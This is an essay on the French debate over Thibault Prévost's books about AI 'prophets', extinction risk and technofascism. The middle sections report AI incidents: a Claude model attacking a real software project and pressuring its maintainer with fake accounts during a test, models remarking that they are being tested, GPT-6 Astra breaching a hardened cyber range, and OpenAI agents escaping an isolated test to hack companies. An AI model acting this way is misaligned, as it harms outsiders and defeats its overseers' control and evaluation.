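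Political leaders did discuss the risk of human extinction from AI in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public weighs risks, reports that it came up in the White House, in Downing Street and at the president's lectern in the European Parliament, all before Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. *Nature*'s editors were worried enough to demand an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". But the European Parliament still passed the AI Act in March 2024, with rules for software that screens job applicants and rates people's credit. The Commission had proposed much of this in 2021, before the alarm, so the Act shows only that the alarm didn't displace such rules.

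Loi and colleagues present the institutional version of the charge in their paper for AlgorithmWatch. They point to money, including $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and to people such as Max Katz, whom a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access, but it doesn't show that senators neglected anything as a result. Of the nine "AI Insight Forums" they held in 2023, one had doomsday in its title, while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

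Their philosophical argument concerns the arithmetic of longtermism, in which even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any harm that affects only the present, so preventing extinction always takes priority over human rights. They add that the 1 percent is only somebody's judgement about an unprecedented event, not a measured frequency like that of a coin toss.

Both points are fair, but the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. And nobody can be confident that the probability is tiny if there is no way to calculate it.

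Their commercial argument is better. They say extinction is a convenient risk for a company to talk about because either AI remains controllable and the profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter, whereas a fine for discrimination would cost money this year. So a company can fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding answering for what its products already do.

AlgorithmWatch wants to put accountability first, with assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights and investigations into data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. Loi and colleagues don't think this sacrifices the future. In their account, rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and without cooperation, states can't deal with an existential threat. They admit that this needs more research, and it is no less speculative than many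 scenarios about AI. Still, a government that can't find out why a welfare algorithm stopped someone's payments is unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence.

### What AI systems have done

None of this bears on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because a warning can be true or false whatever the motive behind it.

Researchers are divided on whether AI could endanger human existence, though NVO says that research has tirelessly refuted the idea. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI reaches human level. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry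 seek them out.

Anyone arguing that AI can't cause a catastrophe would have to explain what would stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one explanation, that a system would have to pass many checkpoints on the way to dangerous power and people could step in at any of them. Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no AI model to sell, give some reason to doubt this.

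In a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project outside the exercise and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's report of October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave if they didn't think so.

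On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, notes that this was easier because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no planted way in, and an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded.

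These results fall far short of what a system would need to cause human extinction. It would have to pursue an aim of its own for a long time, prevent people from switching it off, and find a way to kill people who live far from any computer. Breaking into an undefended network demonstrates none of that, and in the July case the checkpoint worked, since people noticed and no one was harmed. A catastrophic attack on hospitals or a power grid, with a person directing the model, is much closer to what these results show.

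Lux's summary may be right that AI won't end the world, but the evidence is too weak to say that it "cannot". Governments also don't need certainty to act. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for anyone to safely ignore it.

### The danger Prévost sees

The danger that matters to Prévost is political. In its summary, Lux calls the techno-oligarchs "child kings" whom others have allowed to seize power, and ends by asking, without answering, what anyone can do about this.

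He returned to the subject in 2026 with a second book in the same series, *Technologie du coup d'État* ("Technology of the coup d'état"). The title adapts one by the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte, who argued in 1931 that a modern coup is a technical problem and that the Bolsheviks won Petrograd in 1917 by taking the power stations, telephones and railways. *Book club : « Technologie du coup d'État » de Thibault Prévost* (Terouinard, 2026) explains that Prévost finds the equivalent in January 2025, when Donald Trump sent Elon Musk and his Department of Government Efficiency into the American administration. By the book's count, nearly 300,000 government jobs disappeared, and whole sets of public data went to private companies. Programmers are gradually replacing the administration with software designed in Silicon Valley.

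In *Programmer la prise de pouvoir*, Guillaud (2026) says the book dissects a recipe now available to anyone who wants to transform another country's regime. Terouinard concludes from it that deregulation is a political choice voters can reverse, and that one billionaire's departure would not be enough, which Musk's exit from government in May 2025 bears out. She also praises Prévost for moving from personalities to structures, which partly answers the complaint Points d'ancrage made a year earlier.

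This argument doesn't depend on AI being harmless. Musk's engineers had access to the files and the president's backing, which would have made them dangerous even with ordinary software. More capable AI would increase the danger, because a ruler who can replace officials with machines no longer has to worry about officials refusing orders. In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, Puel (2026) also fears AI as an instrument of "domination absolue" and thinks that public anger against AI could bring to power the people who would use it that way.

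The right remedy depends on how powerful the technology is. In a 2024 interview that Terouinard quotes, Prévost said AI was only a "paravent pseudoscientifique", a pseudoscientific screen in front of an ideological story. If that were so, exposing the story would take away much of the prophets' power, and a media critic would be the right person to do it. But models that can break into a hardened network will still be able to do so after everyone has stopped believing in the prophets. Laws then have to set who may own such systems, what they may connect to and who can inspect them. These are largely the powers that people who fear extinction want governments to have.

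## How France received the book and argued over its thesis

French readers of *Les prophètes de l'IA* first discussed its politics. Hubert Guillaud, a journalist who has covered digital technology since the 2000s, reviewed the book on his website Dans les algorithmes on 8 November 2024, five weeks after it came out and three days after Donald Trump won a second term. Framablog republished the review as "Y aura-t-il une alternative au technofascisme ?" ("Will there be an alternative to technofascism?"). Framablog belongs to Framasoft, an association that promotes free software and offers alternatives to services from Google and other large companies, so its readers distrusted Silicon Valley long before ChatGPT.

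Most of the attention came from the left and from technology critics like these. They disagreed with Prévost about where power lies. Points d'ancrage objected in 2025 that he paid too much attention to individual billionaires and too little to capitalism, and Terouinard thought in 2026 that his second book had corrected this. Neither challenged him on whether AI could be as dangerous as the prophets believe, the part of his case with the least evidence.

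### French groups that fear AI

Some people in France also take the danger seriously without having an AI model to sell. Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI, campaigns for a halt to the most powerful general systems. Researchers founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris in 2024. In September 2025 it helped launch an appeal asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that no AI developer may cross. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Thibaut Giraud, who explains philosophy on the YouTube channel Monsieur Phi, wrote a book on language models, *La parole aux machines* (2025), and rejects the idea that they merely parrot their training text.

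All three bear on the general argument that fear of AI is a sales technique, though none of this work is a reply to Prévost's book. Pause IA is hard to reconcile with that argument because it wants to stop the product. Giraud's work matters because Prévost called AI a pseudoscientific screen in front of an ideology in 2024, and that description gets harder to defend as the models become more capable.

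A defender of Prévost could answer that a sincere campaigner may still spread a story that helps the companies. That is possible, but only if the free publicity helps OpenAI more than the campaign for a halt hurts it, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

The argument in France reached its height in September 2026, after a summer in which the companies themselves had begun to call for restraint. At the end of July, more than a thousand people in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to prepare a mechanism for slowing AI down. In August, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks. No laboratory had done as much after the open letter of 2023. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said governments should make international coordination an absolute priority.

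Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. The fullest account is an Agence France-Presse report published in Quebec by Noovo Info as *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»* (2026). Coxon had spent three years working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was more careful. He accused both companies of racing towards a superintelligence able to improve itself and of gambling with people's lives.

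Lux Éditeur asked in its summary of Prévost's book whether the warnings of 2023 were marketing or a real threat. Coxon, who had worked inside both companies, later wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "Ce n'est pas un coup marketing" ("This is not a marketing stunt").

Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he works on safety, publicly agreed with him. He personally estimated the risk that AI kills all humans within the decade at more than 10 percent, though he thought the risk from current models was low. He wrote that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet to ensure that a superhuman AI would obey its makers.

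According to Noovo Info, Coxon considered Anthropic's efforts sincere but thought no company could responsibly build an AI that surpasses people unless states intervened or the whole industry slowed down together. At the beginning of the month, Senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in Congress to suspend development until the United States had a regulator.

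### The French coverage

Coxon's posts reached tens of millions of people within hours, according to *Il démissionne et accuse les géants de l'IA* (Baba Aissa, 2026), an explainer on the technology site Numerama. A Bloomberg story, which The National ran as *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), placed Coxon's resignation in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry.

Some French sites omitted important details. The general-interest site Planet.fr ran Chauvin's *Intelligence artificielle : elle pourrait détruire l'Humanité d'ici 10 ans* (2026), whose headline attributes the ten-year forecast to the researcher who resigned. Coxon had spoken of what AI's builders believe, and of the end of the decade, which is four years away. Only Hubinger, who hadn't resigned, put a number on the risk, and the headline omits that he thought humanity considerably more likely than not to survive.

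Rochefort (2026), in *Anthropic : un chercheur démissionne*, called the predictions extremely worrying. The teaser for her article on the technology site Clubic said that some employees were convinced that models would soon be able to eliminate humanity. "Convinced" is too strong for someone who says "more than 10 percent". At Journal du Geek, Olivier (2026), in *« L'IA pourrait tous nous tuer »*, reported the figure and made clear that only one of two researchers had given it.

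Agence France-Presse did better by mentioning that Anthropic was preparing a giant stock market flotation, so readers could consider who stood to gain. The agency also included Hubinger's low estimate of the danger from existing models and noted that neither company had yet replied to questions.

### Prévost's answer

Prévost replied in his column in the middle of the month, describing the coverage in his title as the "anatomie d'une faillite journalistique" (anatomy of a journalistic failure). In the summary, he names a computer hack by a "civilisation" of machines, Coxon's prophecy and the probabilities of extinction as the ingredients of the panic. He puts "civilisation" and "lanceur d'alerte" (whistleblower) in quotation marks.

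The second pair of quotation marks is defensible. Under French law, a whistleblower is someone who, in good faith and without direct payment, discloses information about a crime or a threat to the public interest. Coxon disclosed mainly what he and his colleagues believe. He published no test result or internal document that an outsider could check, so a newspaper that calls him a whistleblower makes his opinion look like leaked information.

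The charge of journalistic failure also fits Planet.fr fairly well, because its headline combined two people's statements into one forecast and left out the probability, but it doesn't fit Agence France-Presse. An extinction probability can be news even though it is only a judgement, because safety researchers rarely say in public that their employer's product may kill everyone and that the employer has no plan to prevent it.

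Prévost adds that the panic delighted the industry. Coxon's resignation makes this harder to believe, at least as a claim about motives. He accused two companies by name of irresponsibility, one of which was preparing to go public, and asked states to step in. He also reported that his colleagues call the present phase "crunchtime" and "endgame". If that is accurate, they talk this way even when there is no investor or journalist to impress.

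His testimony fits Prévost's other main claim, the comparison with religion, much better. One would expect a religious movement to include people who sincerely believe that the end may come within a few years and who have their own vocabulary for the last phase. Evidence that Anthropic's staff mean what they say therefore strengthens that comparison, but it weakens the case for a deliberate sales pitch. Prévost can keep both claims only by applying them to different people, for example by treating laboratory staff as believers and executives as sellers. Amodei would be hard to place in either group, because he signed the July appeal while his company was preparing its flotation.

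None of this makes Coxon right about the danger, of course. Engineers can be sincere and wrong about what they are building.

### Three answers from the left

The left-wing press didn't simply repeat Prévost's view. Rob Grams was the most willing to take Coxon's warning seriously, in *L'IA va-t-elle vraiment « tous nous tuer » ?* (11 September 2026), published in Frustration Magazine, which describes its subject as the class war. Grams calls Coxon's statement very sensationalist, because Coxon never explains why or how AI would kill everyone, and warns that this kind of buzz has harmful effects. But he begins with the real dangers, among which he includes lost jobs, surveillance, environmental damage and a loss of control over AI itself.

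In one of his two examples, he writes that Elon Musk's company altered its chatbot Grok in 2025 to make it less progressive, and that Grok instead began defending Palestine and denouncing its makers' attempts at censorship. This is weak evidence that a machine has escaped anyone's control. Unwanted answers show that developers can't steer a chatbot precisely, and the chatbot may invent its explanations of their conduct.

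The other example is more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test that was supposed to be isolated, connected to the internet and hacked several companies. Grams asks what the same failure would mean in military drones. He still sees a gap between such incidents and the end of humanity within a few years. He thinks the plausible disasters involve power grids, financial markets, massive cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, but says these remain theoretical for now.

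Frustration Magazine focuses mainly on Coxon's description of the race, which Grams compares to a prisoner's dilemma. In the original puzzle, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. An AI company faces a similar choice. If its rivals stop, it can win the market by continuing. If they continue, it loses its influence by stopping, and the danger remains. So everyone continues, including people who would prefer that everyone stopped. Coxon adds that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, which makes continuing feel like a duty.

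Grams concludes that a technology can in a sense become autonomous, an idea that French technocritique has held since Jacques Ellul. The idea also explains the companies' conduct without assuming a sales pitch. A law or treaty is the usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma, because it lets each player stop without losing to the others. Coxon's view that a private company should not be the one to make this bet is close to Prévost's complaint that unelected people are making decisions for everybody.

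Clément Pouré was far more dismissive in NVO, the CGT union's magazine, on 1 October. In his title, he denies that AI will kill everyone within ten years and promises to explain why "les patrons de la tech" (tech bosses) want to frighten people. Some bosses had issued warnings that summer, but the warning that brought the subject back to the front pages came from an employee who had quit. It is therefore odd for a union magazine to attribute the fear to management.

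The day after, Jean Lou Fourquet and Jean Cattan published an op-ed on Synth, an independent site about technology and politics. Cattan used to be secretary general of France's national digital council, and Fourquet co-wrote a book on the dictatorship of algorithms. In *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?*, Fourquet and Cattan (2026) warn of the "véritables dangers" (real dangers) that AI poses to democracies. With the word "véritable", they contrast their apocalypse with Coxon's, much as Lux contrasts the end of time with the threat to civil society. However, a country can face both, and the danger to elections is the same whatever one concludes about extinction.

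### Alexandre and Sadin

Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and essayist who co-founded the health website Doctissimo, is the French public figure who most resembles Prévost's prophets. He has predicted upheaval from AI for about a decade. In the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he says that AI will surpass the intelligence of nearly all humans in 2027 and that France's next president will govern as superintelligence arrives. He wants to dismiss every senior civil servant who doesn't understand AI and rethink university courses so that students learn to work alongside it.

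Like Sam Altman, he mixes promise and threat. He says AI could rationally govern better than politicians, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous because it is an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity. He concludes that people should not let it improve itself without control or make decisions without their permission.

Prévost would presumably call this a sermon, but Alexandre has given dates, so anyone will be able to check his forecast at the end of 2027. He is also right that mathematicians who thought AI would never solve high-level problems have had to change their minds. His forecast also assumes that success in mathematics will extend to judgement, politics and running a hospital, which is uncertain.

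Both men want to make AI an issue in the 2027 presidential election. Alexandre co-wrote a book that calls the election the "présidentielle de la dernière chance" (last-chance presidential election), and he thinks the state must adapt to the machines before it is too late. Prévost wants the left to ask who chose the machines and who pays for them. A voter who agreed with Alexandre about the pace of change could still prefer Prévost's questions, since rapid change makes it more urgent to decide who controls it.

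The philosopher Éric Sadin is at least as alarmed as Alexandre, but he worries about people's faculties. He has been a critical observer of digital technology for more than fifteen years, according to À contretemps' *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*. He named his 2018 book, *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle*, after Ellul's 1954 classic. In *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), he argues that generative AI takes over writing, speaking and creating, and that people who hand over these abilities will lose them.

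For Sadin, then, the harm comes from AI that works well and people gladly use, and it would be just as great if a public library owned the chatbot. Prévost's argument is about owners, so public control would remove much of the danger he describes. It would do little, however, for a student who no longer writes her own essays.

Sadin also acts on his alarm. When Paris hosted an international AI summit in February 2025, he helped organise a counter-meeting where employees from the private and public sectors, journalists and people from the arts described what AI was doing to their work. He called the summit a "messe propagandiste" (propaganda mass), a religious image Prévost could have used. But Sadin ends his own book with seven demands and seven kinds of action, and when it came out he said that two or three years were left to act. A man who foresees a great loss, sets a deadline and tells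 people what to do fits the broad definition of a prophet quite well. If the form alone is what is wrong with the prophets of Silicon Valley, then the same objection applies to Sadin.

*Intelligence artificielle & technofascisme*, by the anti-industrial Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre, goes further than either. The group regards AI as the machine of machines, the most advanced state of a project to calculate everything in order to control everything. It calls that project totalitarian and thinks critics have nothing to add to what thousands of authors have said about it since Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948. It also accuses the "camp progressiste" of being on familiar terms with the far right. In the group's view, exposing a few Californian billionaires misses the problem, because a machine built for total control would be no better under a left-wing government.

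### The quarrel over "technofascism"

Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet are closer to Prévost. Éditions Divergences published their book *Apocalypse Nerds* in September 2025, a year after his. It describes the ideologues around Trump and the methods they use to purge a state, with examples including migration policy, surveillance and the transfer of government functions to private companies. It also covers the spread of these methods to Europe.

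Prévost describes the alliance as a congregation held together by a common faith, whereas Hadjadji and Tesquet see only common enemies. Their explanation assumes less agreement among the allies, since a Catholic nationalist and an engineer who hopes to upload his mind can want the same regulator abolished without agreeing about God or AI. It also allows for the partners to quarrel once they have beaten their enemies, which would be more surprising if they shared a faith.

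Regnauld (2026) opens *La sommation technologique* with a historical parallel for this, quoting the American historian Robert Paxton. Paxton compared fascist regimes to a two-part glue in which fascist dynamism is the resin and conservative order the hardener, and hatred of liberalism joins them. Regnauld gives one chapter to a French form of technofascism and another to trouble within technocritique. He wants a critique that emancipates people and a "démocratie technique", in which citizens have a say over machines.

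The word has spread to Quebec, where the philosopher Jonathan Durand Folco made technofascism a case study in his book *Fascisme tranquille* (2025). He calls the book both theoretical and militant, and says that he interprets documents and did no fieldwork or specific empirical inquiry. That is a legitimate way to propose a concept, but it can't establish how widespread technofascism is, for instance how many technology executives support authoritarian politics and how many just want lower taxes and a friendly White House.

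Grégory Chatonsky objects that the word makes people look for the wrong thing. In *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, he writes that in the 1930s everyone saw the same Nuremberg parades and giant portraits of Mussolini, whereas on X, software now selects a different feed for each user to produce the strongest emotional response. One program that nobody sees calculates all these feeds, though their variety looks like freedom. He proposes the term "vectofascisme" for this, and says it reveals an industrial production of the "différend", the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's term for a conflict that no one can settle fairly because the two sides share no rule for judging it.

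Prévost studies the predictions famous men make in newspapers that anyone can read. If Chatonsky is right, these predictions are the most visible part of the industry's power and perhaps the least important, since people can argue with a headline but don't know what their feeds have left out. Chatonsky's new word has its own weakness, though, because personalised feeds also serve advertisers, football clubs and the left. Something more than the technique must explain why some of its owners have turned to authoritarian politics.
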